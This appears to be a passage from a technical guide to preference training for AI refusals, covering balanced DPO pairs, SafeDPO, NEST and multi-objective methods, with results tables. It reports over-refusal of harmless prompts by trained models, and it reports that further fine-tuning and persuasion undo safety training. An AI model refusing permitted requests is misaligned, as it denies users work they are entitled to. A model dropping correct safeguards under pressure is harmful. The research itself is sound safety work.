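A toy calculation shows how training a model to refuse a harmful request can also raise the refusal score of a harmless one. Let a request's refusal score be the sum of two learned numbers, $a$ if it asks where to find someone and $b$ if the place is a private home. A request for a private person's home address scores $a + b$, and a request for the address of a mayor's office scores $a$. Both numbers start at 0, and each training step on the home address request raises both by 1. After ten steps, the home address request scores 20 and the mayor's office request scores 10, even though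 the latter never appeared in the training data.

### Refusals as dispreferred responses

The usual remedy is to add pairs in which the prompt is harmless but resembles a harmful one, and a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. In the toy calculation, a training step on the mayor's office request lowers $a$ by 1 and leaves $b$ unchanged. Ten steps on each request give $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, so the mayor's office scores 0 and the home address scores 10. The score now depends only on whether the place is a private home. But the home address scores 10 instead of 20. More generally, penalising refusals on harmless prompts can weaken refusals on harmful ones.

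The harmless prompts need to resemble the harmful ones. A request for a poem has neither feature, so a training step on it would change neither $a$ nor $b$. An experiment by Zbib and colleagues is consistent with this. They built two DPO datasets, each with 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones from a general collection. For the harmless prompts, one dataset paired two helpful answers, and the other paired a helpful answer with a refusal. Using refusals as the dispreferred responses lowered the refusal rate on harmless test prompts by only 0.4 percentage points in the median model. The training prompts were probably so ordinary that the models already answered nearly all of them.

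Training on lookalikes doesn't always reduce unnecessary refusals either. Lu and colleagues added harmless lookalikes from XSTest to their SFT data, then tested the models on 1,319 others from the OR-Bench benchmark. The share of prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 72% to 69% for a smaller Qwen model. XSTest has only 250 such prompts, which may be too few to have much effect among 21,000 other examples.

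Lu and colleagues got better results by adding a stage before safety training, in which the model learned to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently. The three models then answered 71%, 85% and 83% of the OR-Bench prompts. Safety hardly changed in the two larger models and improved in the smallest. But the extra stage damaged some knowledge. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was 39% with the stage and 45% without it. They used SFT for the safety training, so it is unknown whether the stage would help as much before DPO.

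### A balanced set for the address request

The next table applies these ideas to the running example, in which A gives the address, B refuses flatly, and C declines but offers another way to make contact. The matching harmless request is the one for a mayor's office address.

| Pair | Request | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private person's home address | C | A | Withhold a private address |
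| 2 | Private person's home address | C | B | Offer an alternative when declining |
| 3 | Mayor's office address | Gives the address | B | Answer when the address is public |
| 4 | Mayor's office address | Gives the address | C | A polite refusal is also wrong here |
| 5 | Mayor's home address | C | Gives the address | Officials have private homes |
| 6 | Address of the practice where a named dentist works | Gives the address | C | Private people can have public workplaces |

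Pair 4 is easy to overlook, but without it a policy could fit the other three pairs while responding to the question about the mayor's office in C's style, because pairs 1 and 2 raise the probability of C and pair 3 only lowers B. The dispreferred refusals on harmless prompts should therefore include the kind that the rest of the data encourages. If the preferred refusals are long and considerate, a dataset that penalises only curt ones does not correct the most likely form of over-refusal.

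Pairs 5 and 6 remove another shortcut by separating the type of person from the type of address. In the first four pairs, every request about a private person is for a home address, and the only request about an official is for an office address. A policy trained on those four alone could decide by who the person is and give out the mayor's home address. A real dataset would repeat the pattern with many names, wordings and topics, since six pairs about addresses teach nothing about medicines or weapons.

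The set still has weaknesses. Pair 2 contrasts two refusals, and training on many such pairs made models more compliant in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, so a developer should check that the model still refuses harmful prompts after training on them. C is also preferred for some requests and dispreferred for others, which can make likelihood displacement worse.

A response can fall between refusal and full compliance. *Let Them Down Easy* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, distinguishes direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance gives general information that nobody could act on directly. For example, if a user asks how burglars defeat a type of lock, the preferred response might explain the lock's weakness without giving instructions. A developer could mark that response as preferred over a refusal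 in one pair and over full instructions in another, so that the policy learns to avoid both extremes.

### What DPO did to refusals in recent experiments

*DOG-DPO* (2026) points out that a falling attack success rate may only mean that a model refuses more of everything. The refusal rate on harmless prompts therefore has to be measured too. Zbib and colleagues report both. The table shows the share of AraSafe prompts that four models refused before safety training, after SFT on a mix of helpful answers and refusals, and after DPO with refusals as the dispreferred responses on harmless prompts. Each cell gives the rate for harmless prompts first, then harmful ones.

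| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

DPO lowered refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts in the two Qwen models. In ALLaM, it lowered refusals on harmful prompts by four points but barely changed refusals on harmless ones. Training on the same data made Llama refuse more of both. Whether DPO improved the Qwen models depends on how a developer weighs unnecessary refusals against failures to refuse harmful prompts.

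These differences may partly be noise, because Zbib and colleagues ran each DPO setting only once. Two Llama models trained on the dataset with two helpful answers, with only the order of the training file changed, refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. The training software reshuffled the data anyway, so the file order may not explain the gap. Also, not every missed refusal is harmful. Of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, human reviewers judged 25 to be harmful. The others included partial refusals, confused replies and safe redirections.

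Ordinary preference data can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO to two versions of a model that differed in their final stretch of pretraining, using human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. Refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version and 6.8 in the other. In separate runs with a lower learning rate, both versions still refused about 50% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that are particularly easy to mistake for harmful ones. Because a model can refuse both too many harmless prompts and too few harmful ones, making it more compliant overall would fix only the over-refusal.

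*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found similar variation between models trained for another kind of refusal, declining questions that an image doesn't contain enough evidence to answer. After DPO, two InternVL models refused 31% and 40% of these questions and a Qwen model refused 89%, with no false refusals detected on a set of answerable questions. A recipe that worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

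### Stock refusals and the NEST selection rule

The wording of the preferred refusals may affect how long their effect lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn any arbitrary string, and loses it just as easily. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Half of its responses to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for the harmless ones appeared in only about 1% of responses.

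They then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe response written for each prompt. The model learned to reproduce both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on new prompts. When it was trained on responses written for each prompt, its outputs matched the targets much less closely. Much of this difference follows from the design, because the model had only one sentence to learn in the fixed cases, and it could not be expected to reproduce a prompt-specific response word for word.

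Before any training on these targets, the fixed refusal produced a gradient of length 58.6 and the unrelated sentence one of 54.4, compared with 7.3 for the prompt-specific responses. Fitting the fixed refusal therefore required a much larger change to the model than fitting the prompt-specific responses. However, the measurement used only four prompts, and the targets differed in length.

The best evidence that stock refusals are fragile comes from SFT. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses, then on another 10,000 harmless examples. During the extra training, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 41.9% to 79.8% when the safe responses were stock refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% when they explained the harm in each request.

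Their method, naturalness-enhanced safety targets (NEST), also has a version for DPO. Like Li and colleagues' self-generated refusals, its preferred responses come from the policy, but NEST selects them from ordinary samples. For each prompt, the policy writes 50 responses. A reward model gives each one a helpfulness score $r$, and a cost model gives it a harmfulness score $c$, which is negative for a safe response. The rule then works as follows:

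- **Preferred response.** Among the responses with $c$ below a small threshold (0.1 in their data), take the one with the lowest product $r \times c$. This favours responses that are both helpful and clearly safe. If no response is below the threshold, discard the prompt.
- **Dispreferred response, if any sample is unsafe.** Take the most harmful one.
- **Dispreferred response, if every sample is safe but some are unhelpful.** Among the unhelpful ones, take the response with the worst balance of helpfulness and safety.
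- **Dispreferred response, if every sample is safe and helpful.** Take the one with the highest product $r \times c$, which is the least convincing combination of the two qualities.

Suppose C scores $r = 1$ and $c = -2$, B scores $-1$ on both, and A scores $c = 3$. The product of $r$ and $c$ is $-2$ for C and $1$ for B, so C is the preferred response. A is the dispreferred response because it is the only unsafe one. If the policy never gives out the address, the rule pairs C with B instead. On the mayor's office request, a refusal would score as safe but unhelpful, so the same rule could make it the dispreferred response.

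Selecting the response with the smallest product is flawed when every safe response is unhelpful, because multiplying two negative scores gives a positive number. Of two refusals with helpfulness $r = -1$, the rule would select one with harmfulness $c = -1$ over one with $c = -3$, although the second is safer and no less helpful. A developer could avoid this by putting both scores on a common scale and subtracting harmfulness from helpfulness.

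Zhang and colleagues compared NEST with DPO on the human-labelled pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, using 10,000 prompts from that dataset. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions to see how much of the safety training survived. The table gives the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, as rated by a judge model.

| Model | Dataset pairs, after DPO | NEST, after DPO | Dataset pairs, after further fine-tuning | NEST, after further fine-tuning |
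|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |

NEST made Vicuna and Alpaca safer immediately after DPO, while Mistral had almost no room to improve. Further fine-tuning on harmless data undid most of the safety training in every model. NEST kept an advantage of two to four points, but Vicuna and Alpaca lost slightly more safety with NEST than with the dataset's pairs. Alpaca's harmful answers, for example, rose by 26 points with NEST and by 20 without it. The DPO results are therefore weaker evidence than the SFT results that safety training lasts longer with natural responses.

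The NEST models scored one to two points lower after DPO on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, but the gap disappeared after further fine-tuning. Lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, because a good answer may use different words.

NEST's selection rule may contribute little, and using safe samples from the policy may matter more than how a developer chooses among them. In a separate test on Alpaca, Zhang and colleagues replaced NEST's preferred response with a randomly chosen safe one. The random choice gave 11.9% harmful answers after DPO, compared with 13.3% for NEST, and both gave about 61% after further fine-tuning. Choosing the safe response with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one most probable under the model, gave 14.8% after DPO and 58.6% after further fine-tuning. NEST's result after DPO was 58.1% in the main experiment, so the two tests must have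 differed in some other way.

The rule also discards the prompts on which the policy most needs training. On 34% of prompts, none of Alpaca's 50 samples was safe enough, and for the other two models the figure was about 11%. A developer could recover these prompts by writing a preferred response or taking one from another model.

There is no sign that natural refusals reduce over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured it only after SFT, when the model refused 9.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts with NEST and 9.2% with stock refusals. Better wording doesn't teach a model which requests to refuse. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) shows how hard this can be to learn when harmful requests look harmless. It used DPO to train models to refuse disguised attacks on the tools a model can operate, with a fixed message as the preferred response. Even the best model failed a strict refusal test on two-thirds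 of the attacks.

### Changing the image so that the right response changes

The balanced set relies on pairs of similar prompts that need different responses. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for models that process images as well as text. They kept the text the same and edited the image. For instance, a request for help planning an event becomes unsafe if the image shows a riot. Their dataset has 53,101 prompts, including 10,115 pairs with identical text and opposite safety labels. They edited some images to make a request safe and others to make it unsafe, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the label.

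Each prompt has a preferred and a dispreferred response for ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues chose the preferred one by a weighted sum of harmlessness and helpfulness scores. They also added a loss that compares the same response under two images. If $y$ is the preferred response for image $m$ and text $q$, and $m'$ is the image with the opposite label, this loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m', q)}\right)$$

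A policy can't lower this loss by refusing everything. Suppose $y$ is a refusal and $\beta = 0.1$. If training raises its log-probability by 10 under both images, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. If training raises it by 10 only under the unsafe image, the loss falls to 0.313. Ordinary DPO on the unsafe prompt would lower its loss equally for both changes. Wu and colleagues tested only images, but the same idea could apply to text alone, by comparing C's probability on the request for a private home address with its probability on the request for the mayor's office.

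Wu and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average share of safe responses across eight benchmarks rose from 71.5% before safety training to 96.9% for Qwen2-VL, from 80.8% to 96.9% for InternVL3.5, and from 92.0% to 96.4% for Qwen3-VL. The new dataset also gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than four earlier datasets. Removing the image pairs and their loss from Qwen2-VL's training worsened this balance, which suggests that the contrast between images contributed to the result. However, the model that judged safety in these tests had also helped label the training prompts.

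Preference training could still raise over-refusal above that of the original models. For Qwen2-VL, the rate depended on the amount of preference data:

| Training examples | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 93.2% | 7.0% |
| 20,000 | 95.9% | 8.9% |
| 30,000 | 96.7% | 8.5% |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.9% | 6.3% |

Over-refusal rose as the number of training examples grew to 20,000 and then fell, while safety stayed high. The model may learn quickly to refuse more often but need more examples to learn which images make a request harmful. A developer who stopped at 20,000 examples because safety had levelled off would have ended up with the model at its most over-cautious.

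### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

One-sided data causes the same problem when a user argues with a model. A model should keep a correct answer under pressure but change a wrong one when the user corrects it. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested both with a framework called DuET-PD. A model answers a multiple-choice question about safety or general knowledge, and a simulated user then spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong.

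One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two datasets. The "resist" dataset rewarded correct initial answers and rebuttals of misleading arguments. The "holistic" dataset added pairs in which accepting a valid correction is the preferred response. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after three turns.

| Questions | Training | Gave up a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction |
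|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Safety | Resist | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Safety | Holistic | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Knowledge | Resist | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Knowledge | Holistic | 73.5% | 89.4% |

The resist dataset taught the model to keep its answer whether that answer was right or wrong, a rule that fits every pair in the dataset. On safety questions, adding valid corrections restored nearly all of the model's tendency to change wrong answers and kept most of the resistance. The corrections weakened resistance more on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up almost three-quarters of its correct answers. Changing only wrong answers requires distinguishing them from correct ones, and the model had initially answered only 38% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 89% of the safety questions.

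The published rates imply that each trained model initially got only about 50 safety questions wrong, so the figures for accepting corrections on safety come from few questions. Tan and colleagues did, however, test seven styles of argument on each. Multiple-choice questions also have fixed right answers. In an open conversation about the home address, the user might claim to be the person's sister, and the model couldn't check. Pairs for such cases would have to teach the model which claims, even if true, should change its response.

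## Putting helpfulness and harmlessness labels into one objective

A developer who writes pairs by hand, as in the balanced set above, chooses the preferred response while writing them. Public safety datasets leave part of that choice to the developer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels can favour different responses, and the dataset also marks each response as safe or unsafe. DPO needs one preferred response per pair, so the developer has to combine these labels.

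In the private address example, annotators may label A (gives the address) as more helpful and C (declines and helps) as more harmless. If a dataset recorded only which response was "better", some annotators would choose A and others C, depending on which quality they had in mind, and the policy would learn a mixture of two rules.

### What a weight decides

One solution is to score both qualities and add the scores. Let $h$ be a response's helpfulness score, $s$ its harmlessness score and $w$ the weight on helpfulness. Response $y$ then beats response $y'$ when

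$$w\,\big(h(y) - h(y')\big) + (1-w)\,\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) > 0$$

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for two pairs of responses that show what the weight does. In the first pair, a user asks for a senator's home address, and one response discloses it while the other refuses. In the second, a user wants a phishing website to collect personal data. Both responses refuse, but only one offers help with a legitimate site.

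| Comparison | Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference | Wins if the weight on helpfulness is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure against refusal | +10.09 | −45.38 | 0.82 |
| Safe alternative against bare refusal | +16.87 | −6.19 | 0.27 |

Any weight between 0.27 and 0.82 gives the sensible result in both cases. But the pairs come from different prompts and models, so this range may not suit other data.

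The thresholds also depend on the scales of the two scorers. These scales are arbitrary, since multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would not change its rankings. The next table shows the effect of rescaling the harmlessness scores.

| Harmlessness scores | Disclosure wins above | Safe alternative wins above | Choices at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.82 | 0.27 | Refusal, safe alternative |
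| Divided by 10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | Disclosure, safe alternative |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 | Refusal, bare refusal |

Equal weights can therefore produce a model that gives out addresses or one that never offers an alternative. A developer should choose the weight by looking at which preference pairs it reverses, and recheck it after changing either scorer.

Weighting the losses instead can't produce the sensible result in both pairs. Each pair appears twice in training, once with its helpfulness label and once with its harmlessness label, and the two DPO losses get weights $w$ and $1-w$. If the labels disagree, the best margin for the more helpful response is $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, regardless of the size of the score differences. The policy therefore learns to prefer both the disclosure and the safe alternative when $w$ is above 0.5, and both refusals when $w$ is below 0.5. At 0.5, the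 labels cancel and the policy learns no preference.

Some developers avoid the problem by discarding pairs whose labels disagree. Vu and colleagues found that this lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tried. The same reward models labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the finding may partly reflect those models' biases. Still, discarding disagreements would remove both pairs in the first table, which teach a model to withhold an address and to offer an alternative.

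Some disagreements between helpfulness and harmlessness labels aren't worth keeping. In another of their examples, two refusals have the same ending, but one scores 0.25 lower on helpfulness and 2.69 higher on harmlessness. A weighted sum will rank one above the other here too, although the scores probably differ only because of phrasing.

### From a weight to a limit

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a limit on the average cost of responses. They trained a reward model and a separate cost model, which gives unsafe responses a positive cost. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below that limit. To do this, they trained the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

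The multiplier acts as the weight, but training adjusts it. With the scores above, the refusal ranks above the disclosure when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.22, and the safe alternative ranks above the bare refusal when $\lambda$ is below 2.73. The developer chooses how much harm to allow instead of choosing a weight, which is harder to interpret.

A limit on the average cost can allow harmful responses, because very safe responses offset them. The disclosure above has a cost of 30.25 and the refusal a cost of −15.13. A model that disclosed the address one time in three and refused otherwise would have an average cost just below zero, so it would satisfy a limit of zero.

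### SafeDPO step by step

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a stricter rule, that the policy must never give an unsafe response. Its four-step method needs helpfulness preferences and a safe or unsafe label for each response, but no reward model, cost model or sampling during training.

One way to combine the labels is to give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and leave the helpfulness rewards of safe responses unchanged. The optimal policy then gives unsafe responses a probability of zero. For example, suppose the reference model writes an unsafe response A 60% of the time, a flat refusal B 30% of the time and another safe response C 10% of the time, and their helpfulness rewards are 2, 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, training for helpfulness alone would raise A to nearly 100%. With A excluded, C rises to 99.99%.

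A safe response is now preferred to an unsafe one with certainty. Between two safe responses, the helpfulness label still determines which is preferred. The order of two unsafe responses doesn't matter, because the optimal policy assigns both a probability of zero.

The dataset needs to be changed to match. The table shows what happens to each kind of pair, where E is the response that gives the person's phone number.

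| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the pair | C stays preferred to B |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the pair | C stays preferred to a garbled disclosure |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the labels | B becomes preferred to A |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the pair | A and E |

This rule gives the sensible result in both scored pairs without any weight. The disclosure is unsafe, as the sign of its cost shows, so SafeDPO swaps the preference in that pair. The safe alternative and the bare refusal are both safe, so the more helpful one stays preferred.

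**Add an offset to mixed pairs.** The ordinary DPO loss would work on the changed dataset, but Kim and colleagues add one hyperparameter, $\Delta$. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(m_\theta - \Delta)$$

where $m_\theta$ is the usual DPO margin. Pairs of two safe responses have no offset. The paper calls $\Delta$ a safety margin, but it is a constant that changes how long training keeps pushing. Without it, the weight on a mixed pair starts at 0.5 and soon fades, as in ordinary DPO. With $\Delta = 10$, the value in the main experiments, the weight starts near 1 and doesn't fall to 0.5 until the margin reaches 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio between the two responses has to move by 100 for that to happen.

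#### What the guarantee covers

Kim and colleagues prove that the changed dataset leads to the same optimum as the strict rule, whatever the value of $\Delta$. The proof assumes that helpfulness rewards are bounded and that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum total probability $\delta$. They also show that a finite penalty on unsafe responses is enough to keep their total probability below $\varepsilon$, if the penalty is at least

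$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

In the address example, the helpfulness rewards span a range of 2, and safe responses make up 40% of the reference model's output. At $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of about 2.7 keeps disclosures below 0.1% of responses.

The claim about $\Delta$ is weaker than it sounds. The safe response wins every mixed pair in the changed dataset, so the best margin is infinite, as it is for any pair with a single label, and subtracting a constant doesn't change that. The constant does change where a real training run stops, and Kim and colleagues report that $\Delta = 50$ made responses less helpful. They explain that with a very large offset, the loss pushes against unsafe responses with constant strength, much like the unweighted training that made models degenerate in the original DPO experiments.

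The guarantee also depends on correct safety labels, and automatic labels can be wrong on harmless questions. Vu and colleagues list three answers to the question "What is Silk Road on The Dark Web?", all of which describe a historical marketplace. The cost model released with Safe RLHF rated all three unsafe. With such labels, SafeDPO would discard any pair of these answers and reverse the preference in any pair where one of them was preferred to a refusal.

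#### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The first two columns are scores from a reward model and a cost model. On the helpfulness scale, the SFT model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. The last two columns are XSTest results judged by GPT-5.1. Dashes mark results published only in a chart.

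| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses | Safe responses to XSTest's unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 38.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 9.0 | 50.5% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 1.0 | 76.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | – | – | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | – | – | 86.0% | 2.4% |
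| SafeDPO | 4.9 | 97.2% | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was the safest by a clear margin, and models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters gave similar results. The second row shows that it is not enough to remove pairs in which the more helpful response is unsafe. These pairs directly compare a harmful response with a safe one, so removing them discards information that training can use if the preference is swapped.

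It is less clear how much of the gain comes from swapping and how much from the offset. In a separate test, adding $\Delta = 10$ to DPO on harmlessness labels raised the share of safe responses from 76.8% to 93.9% and the helpfulness score from 1.0 to 3.4. This closes most of the gap to SafeDPO, although Kim and colleagues call the improvements from the offset modest. They also report that SafeDPO was already very safe without the offset, so either change alone may be enough to remove most unsafe responses.

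SafeDPO's main drawback was over-refusal. It refused 31 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while SACPO, another method discussed below, refused 6. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict rule, but the rule forbids only unsafe responses, and a good answer to a harmless question is safe. The training data is a more likely cause, because it consists of risky questions and so contains few pairs that penalise unnecessary refusals. The large offset may have made this worse, but the XSTest comparison used only $\Delta = 10$, so it can't separate the effect of the offset from that of the data.

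Human raters gave a different picture of helpfulness. Five people judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions:

| Model | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The reward model scored SafeDPO above the SFT model on helpfulness, but human raters ranked the SFT model far ahead. The raters were told to ignore morality and safety when judging helpfulness, so a clear answer to a harmful question counted as helpful. The dataset's annotators had evidently used "helpful" differently. A developer who combines the two labels therefore needs to know whether the helpfulness label already includes some judgement about safety, because if it does, the combined objective counts safety twice.

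### Other ways to combine the labels

Several other methods also train on both kinds of label but combine them at different points.

| Method | How the labels combine | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) | A harmlessness score shifts the margin on helpfulness pairs | A weight |
| Stepwise alignment (SACPO) | Training for helpfulness, then for safety | The strength of each stage |
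| Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) | A single ranking built from both labels | The ranking rule |
| Bregman safety optimisation (BSO) | SafeDPO's changes to the data, with another loss | An offset and an amplification factor |
| Reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives (RACO) | Separate losses, with a correction when their gradients conflict | A weight and the size of the correction |

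#### Weighted margins

MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for the policy that is optimal under the weighted sum of the two rewards. Under that policy, the DPO margin equals the difference in the weighted sum. Solving for the helpfulness part and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for pairs with helpfulness labels:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{m_\theta - (1-w)\,(s^+ - s^-)}{w}\right)$$

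$s^+$ and $s^-$ are the harmlessness scores of the more and less helpful responses, so the method needs a trained reward model. For the senator's address at $w = 0.5$, the term in brackets is 45.4 when training begins, and the weight on the pair is almost zero. MODPO therefore keeps the model from learning to disclose the address from the helpfulness label. But this loss can only raise the more helpful response relative to the other, so the model never learns to refuse from a single label on that pair. SafeDPO trains the model to refuse by swapping the two responses in the pair.

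#### Successive stages

SACPO trains for helpfulness first and then trains the resulting policy for safety. If each stage reached its exact optimum, the order wouldn't matter. The first stage would multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{h/\beta_1}$ and the second would multiply the result by $e^{s/\beta_2}$, which is equivalent to one stage with a combined reward. The ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ would be the weight on safety relative to helpfulness.

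In practice, the second stage of training can undo gains from the first. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared staged and simultaneous DPO on a Llama 3 model, though it didn't test SACPO itself. With pairs selected from 16 samples per prompt, both versions gave harmless responses more than 99% of the time, but the staged version won 40% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 54% for the simultaneous version.

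#### A combined ranking

BFPO merges helpfulness preferences and safety labels into one ranking, then trains on it with a single supervised loss. Building such a ranking requires deciding whether a safe but useless response should rank above a useful but harmful one, and what to do with two harmful responses. SafeDPO ranks the safe response higher for every request and discards pairs in which both responses are harmful. Training on those pairs can make the less harmful response more likely, as with A and E earlier.

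#### Matching ratios

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats safety training as matching two ratios. The first is how often people choose the less helpful-looking response in a pair over the other. The second is computed from the policy and the reference model, and includes a fixed penalty $C$ for unsafe responses. If the two ratios agree for every pair, the policy is optimal for helpfulness minus the penalty. Many measures of the distance between the ratios have this optimum, and each gives a different loss. One of these losses, combined with SafeDPO's changes to the data, gives SafeDPO.

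The losses differ in how strongly they weight a mixed pair. In SafeDPO the weight can't exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a loss whose weight on a mixed pair starts at about $e^{(1+\lambda)C}/4$, where $\lambda$ is an amplification factor. They describe their $C$ as moderate, but at their chosen settings of $C = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the starting weight is about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. Their training caps the length of each gradient, which prevents an enormous step. But if the code follows the formula, a mixed pair will far outweigh every pair of safe responses in its batch, so the model would learn little about which of two safe responses is better.

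The proof doesn't fully cover the practical method either, because it concerns the original helpfulness labels and the practical method swaps labels first. After the swap, the safe response is labelled as preferred in every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, so the best margin is again infinite.

#### Conflicting gradients

RACO (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*) keeps the two DPO losses separate. It computes a gradient for each loss and takes their weighted average. If following the average would make one objective worse, RACO adjusts the step towards a direction that is better for both.

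Suppose the helpfulness gradient is $(4, 0)$, the harmlessness gradient is $(-1, 1)$ and the weights are equal. The average is $(1.5, 0.5)$. A small step against it lowers each loss in proportion to the inner product of the average with that loss's gradient. The inner product is 6 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, so the helpfulness loss would fall and the harmlessness loss would rise. RACO adds a correction to the average, here half as long as the average, that points along the harmlessness gradient. The result is about $(0.94, 1.06)$, and the inner products become 3.8 and 0.12, so both losses fall. RACO also caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it, which stops the correction from favouring a low-priority objective.

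Combining both kinds of label in one objective can help when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict across different pairs. It can't resolve opposite labels on the same pair, because their gradients point in exactly opposite directions and no step improves both. Such pairs are common. In the summarisation data that Chen and colleagues used for another experiment, 60% of pairs had a better summary that was also the longer one, while the second objective favoured the shorter.

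RACO's convergence theorem shows only that the gradient of the weighted loss is zero at any point where RACO settles, and ordinary weighted training could stop at the same point. Any advantage must therefore come from the path training takes or from where a short run ends.

### Comparing methods by their Pareto frontiers

A method that is safer but less helpful than another may differ only in how it weights harmlessness against helpfulness. To compare methods fairly, researchers train each one at several weights and plot helpfulness against harmlessness. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on the other. In the SafeDPO table, DPO trained on harmlessness labels is off the frontier because SafeDPO scores higher on both helpfulness and safe responses. No method in the table beats either version of DPO trained on helpfulness labels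 in this way, so the choice between them and SafeDPO depends on the relative importance of helpfulness and safety.

| Source | Training data | Models that score the responses | Further judge | Results per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | A reward model and a cost model | GPT-4 | One setting |
| Nguyen and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | The same two models | DeepSeek-V4 | One setting on each of two models |
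| Chen and colleagues | BeaverTails | Two scoring models supplied with the dataset | GPT-5.1 | Five weights on each of four models |

Only Chen and colleagues trace a frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness for each method. They compare RACO with a plain weighted loss and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model, on Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion parameters. RACO generally had the best frontier. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other two methods but much more helpful.

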